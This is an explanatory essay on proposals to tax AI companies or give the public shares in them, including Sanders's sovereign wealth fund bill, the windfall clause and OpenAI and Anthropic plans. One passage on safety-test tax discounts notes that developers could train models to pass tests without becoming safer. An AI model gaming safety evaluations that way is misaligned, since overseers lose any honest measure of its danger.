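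## Taxes on AI and public shares in AI companies

A government can collect money from AI companies without showing that anyone owns the training data. It could use the money to support people who get nothing from a copyright settlement, such as a translator of instruction manuals. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to raise this money, from taxes on AI use to a public fund that would own half of the largest developers.

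### Three purposes of a tax

A tax on AI can discourage harm, move money from people who gain from AI to people who lose from it, or pay for the inspectors who enforce AI laws. Faivre and Cen argue that the purpose should determine the tax base, which is what the government measures and taxes. The base has to be closely tied to the harm if the tax is meant to discourage it, and to the money if the tax is meant to redistribute, even if the tax changes nobody's conduct.

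| Harm | Possible tax base | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Electricity that data centres use | Data centres can move |
| Jobs lost to AI | Businesses' purchases of AI services | Also taxes uses that help workers |
| Market power of a few developers | Profits above a normal return | Does not change conduct |
| Catastrophic risk | The same profits, at the largest developers | Careful and careless developers pay the same rate |
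| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Perhaps none | A price suggests that violations are for sale |

Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The other taxes in the table are still ideas.

The weakness on catastrophic risk is serious, but a government could reduce it by giving a discount to developers whose models pass public safety tests. If a 10% tax on revenue fell to 5% for those that pass, a developer with $100 billion in revenue would save $5 billion a year, a much stronger incentive than New York's $1 million fine. The discount would also give developers an incentive to train their models to pass the tests without making them any safer, so inspectors would have to keep changing the tests.

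Those inspectors would cost very little. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. A 0.1% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise ten times that and hardly affect prices. But the tax would guarantee the centre a budget only if the law reserved the money for it.

### Who finally pays, and who gets away

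| Tax on | Who finally pays | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | AI users if developers compete, otherwise partly developers | Train abroad, or own the machines if only rented ones count |
| Tokens sold to customers | The same | Run a free model on one's own computers |
| Excess profits | Mostly shareholders | Report profits abroad, or spend them |
| Company shares | Existing shareholders, including pension savers | Start the next company abroad |

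A tax on tokens applies where customers use AI, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its data centre. Irwin and colleagues consider this one of its main advantages over a tax levied where companies host their models. They propose first checking developers' token counts from outside and later inspecting their internal systems, though they acknowledge unsolved technical problems at both stages. The tax would not apply to a law firm running a free downloaded model in its office, or to a developer training its own models, because neither involves a sale of tokens.

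Unlike a royalty, a fixed charge per token does not shrink as AI gets cheaper, but the total charge for a task falls if AI models need fewer tokens. Suppose a task takes 1,000 tokens and the government charges 0.315 for them, the amount that corrected excess automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. If a new AI model needs 100 tokens for the same task, the charge falls to 0.0315, even though the worker still loses her job.

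A tax on computing power would cover training too. Faivre and Cen warn that if it applied only to rented machines, large developers would build their own data centres to avoid the tax. They suggest taxing each unit of computing power used, including what a company uses on its own machines.

A tax on excess profits leaves a normal return untaxed. Suppose a developer has invested $100 billion and could have earned 8% elsewhere. If it makes a profit of $30 billion, the first $8 billion is tax-free, and it owes $11 billion at a 50% tax rate on the other $22 billion. It keeps $19 billion, which is still more than the $8 billion it could have earned elsewhere. If it instead spends the $22 billion on a new training run and can deduct the full cost at once, it owes nothing that year. The tax would also raise little at first, because OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make a profit at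 all (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

In the longer run, AI could shrink the wages that governments tax most. Korinek and Lockwood find that taxes on consumption could then become the main source of revenue. Displaced workers would pay those taxes too, so they would benefit only if the government gave them back more than it took. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems run themselves and use much of what they produce. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting fish. Taking too many this year leaves fewer to breed, so the best catch depends on how much people value fish now over fish later.

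### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a voluntary alternative to a profits tax. A developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output. That is now roughly $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has earned. If a developer made $2 trillion in profit in a year and had promised 20% of everything above the threshold, it would owe $160 billion, or $20 for each person on Earth.

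The promise costs companies almost nothing while such profits are unlikely, and the money could go to people in any country, which is rarely true of a national tax. But companies can decline to sign, and those that sign may later want to withdraw. In 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the limit when it restructured in 2025. A clause would also not help workers who lost their jobs before profits reached the threshold.

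### Half the stock of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious proposal on 18 June 2026. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, data centres or advanced robotics would give half its stock to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business, so the public would own a share of only that part. Seven commissioners, including one representative of labour and one expert in AI safety, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress.

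In Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The sum is right if the fund is worth $7 trillion and all the money goes to direct payments:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 342 million people = $1,023 each

At a more cautious 4%, each person would receive about $820. Either amount is far more than the $29 from a 10% royalty on $100 billion of revenue, but for a worker who has lost $15,000 a year in income, $1,023 would replace only 7% of the loss. If the same $350 billion went only to displaced workers, it could pay 23 million of them $15,000 each, but workers in Manila would still get nothing.

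Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. It holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, compared with about $20,500 per American in the proposed AI fund. Alaska can draw about 5% of its fund each year, but most of that pays for the state government. Sanders would also use some of the AI fund's money for health care, education and housing, so the payments would be less than $1,023.

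The AI fund would also have trouble finding cash for the dividend, because fast-growing companies pay out little or nothing to shareholders. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to raise the money, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 30% within ten years, and the public would lose votes as a result.

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders's bill to tax AI companies was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could then veto it. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reports that Trump has also spoken of making the public a partner in AI companies. He did not thereby endorse a 50% tax.

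The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults, and 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CNBC report that Stanciuc cites refers to US workers, not US adults. If Verasight asked only people with jobs, the result leaves out pensioners, some of whom live on savings invested in these same companies. The wording of the question may have affected the figure more than chance, which would usually move it by only about two percentage points in a random sample of this size.

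### What Kelly, OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Senator Mark Kelly proposed a more modest fund in September 2025, in a policy blueprint rather than a bill, according to Akin's *Sen. Kelly Unveils "AI for America" Plan* (2025). Leading AI companies would pay into an AI Horizon Fund, which would support worker training and improvements to energy and technology infrastructure. Kelly's *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that would instead bring developers and local communities together early when companies plan AI infrastructure.

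OpenAI published its own ideas in April 2026. They include a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "early and exploratory".

Three months later, OpenAI was considering giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, though talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values that stake at $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. A fund that paid out 5% of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants other developers to do the same. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the yearly payment would be about $100 per person. But Google,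 Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake*.

Anthropic's plan depends on how many people lose their jobs. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes savings accounts for all Americans that could hold shares in AI companies, starting while unemployment is still around 5%. The accounts would extend an existing federal programme for newborns, but the company concedes that they grow too slowly to help workers who lose their jobs soon. At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support rules and incentives that control how quickly firms replace workers, provided they apply to every firm. Beyond that, it suggests levies on AI use, among other taxes, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

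Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, similarly suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* funding long-term income support with taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains. None of this commits Anthropic to handing over stock. The summary of Sanders's bill lists the company as having proposed a national wealth fund, but Anthropic had included the idea in a collection that it said did not necessarily represent its positions.

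### Objections to a public fund

The bill's "one-time" tax would also apply to new companies, each of which would lose half its stock when its AI sales reached $200 million. Suppose an investor would put $100 into a start-up and expect to get back $180. If the government takes half the stock, she can expect only $90 and would do better to keep her money. She would invest if the government also paid half the costs, because she would then put in $50 and expect $90 back. Taking stock in an existing company cannot discourage investment already made, but investors may reasonably fear that the government will do it again.

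Analysts quoted by The Center Square predict that the tax would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved if Americans continued to run it from the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. That rule would stop OpenAI from avoiding the tax by registering in Ireland. It would not cover a new company that former OpenAI engineers started in Toronto, but a tax on tokens sold to Americans would.

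Another objection is that the fund would put all the public's money into one industry. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, invests oil money in thousands of companies so that Norwegians depend less on oil. If AI shares lost half their value, the $1,023 payment would fall to about $512. Sanders replies that the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who relied on the payment would lose half of it.

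There is also a good argument for concentrating the fund in AI companies. If they become extremely profitable by replacing workers, the fund would pay most when people need it most. A fund that held shares in all kinds of companies would protect people less against that outcome. It would be safer if AI companies earned less than investors expected, but then fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI. The best mix depends on which of these outcomes worries people more.

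### Effects on automation and on catastrophic risk

Most of these proposals would share the gains from AI without changing how it is built or used. A developer that gave up half its profit or half its stock would still maximize its profit by charging the same price, so a translation agency would have as much reason as before to buy its system and lay off translators. The agency's decision would change only if the system became more expensive or the law restricted layoffs.

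A tax on profits can affect catastrophic risk if its rate rises steeply with profits. Suppose three developers compete, and the winner earns 1,000 while the others earn 100 each. If their chances are equal, each expects to earn 400. If one of them skips safety work to raise its chance of winning from one third to one half, it expects to gain 150, or 37.5% of the 400 it has at stake. A flat 50% tax halves both amounts, so skipping safety work is as tempting as before.

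Now suppose the government takes 80% of all profit above 200. The winner keeps 360, so each company expects about 187 and would gain about 43, or 23% of its stake, by skipping safety work. A smaller increase in danger would be enough to deter it than without the tax. In Gan's model of the race, completely removing the advantage of arriving first cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. But the tax would have to cover all the leading developers, including foreign ones, and some may want to be first for reasons other than money.

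| Instrument | Jobs automated | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens sold only to consumers | Hardly any change | Hardly any change |
| Tax on tokens sold to businesses | Fewer, if the tax is high | Little change, since it misses training |
| Tax on computing power | Somewhat fewer, if the tax is high | Lower if it slows all developers and safety research continues |
| Flat tax on excess profits | No direct change | No direct change |
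| Steep windfall tax, or a clause that every developer signs | No direct change | Lower, because winning is worth less |
| Tax discount for passing safety tests | No direct change | Lower, if the tests measure real danger |
| Shares without votes | No direct change | No direct change |
| Shares with votes | Depends on how the owner votes | Depends on how the owner votes |

Even a tax that changes no company's incentives can reduce harm, depending on how the government spends the money. Paying for retraining helps displaced workers find work sooner, and paying for inspectors makes it harder for developers to hide near misses.

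### Whether a part-owner would restrain AI companies

A fund that owned half of every developer would have a reason for caution that the developers lack. In Gan's model, each of the three companies counts only a third of the safety benefit of a delay, while a shareholder in all three counts the whole benefit and would want them to slow down together. The commission could use its votes to press for that. With exactly half the votes in each company, it could block a choice of directors but not impose its own.

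If the government held a 5% stake in OpenAI alone, it would gain whenever OpenAI beat a competitor. It would also have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit one of the company's releases, as Axios notes. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's reported offer of the stake became public days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6. That timing does not prove a motive, but Zuckerman thinks a public fund that owns AI shares may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The stake could also encourage risky spending, since a government that owns part of OpenAI is more likely to rescue it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Sanders's bill bars its fund from paying for such a rescue, but Congress could still pay for one with other money.

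However, the government already profits from AI companies through taxes. Suppose it blocks a model that would have earned a developer $10 billion. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it gives up $2.1 billion. A 5% stake would raise that loss to about $2.5 billion, and a 50% stake to about $6 billion. In purely financial terms, OpenAI's offer would add little to the existing conflict of interest, while Sanders's bill would nearly triple it.

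The political pressure could be stronger than these sums suggest, because voters would notice a smaller cheque, while few know how much tax OpenAI pays. Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend by about half in 2016, and the next governor won office in 2018 after promising larger payments. A president who delayed a dangerous model could face the same anger over smaller cheques. The commissioners would have to promote both public safety and the fund's finances.

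Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected the government's income from offshore oil and oversaw safety on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, the government split up the agency because these tasks conflicted. Amodei's proposal for AI would avoid this conflict within the agency. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for specific dangers, and the government could block those that failed without owning shares in the companies that made them. But if the government also had a wealth fund, the officials who decided whether to block a model would still work for an administration that had promised voters a dividend.
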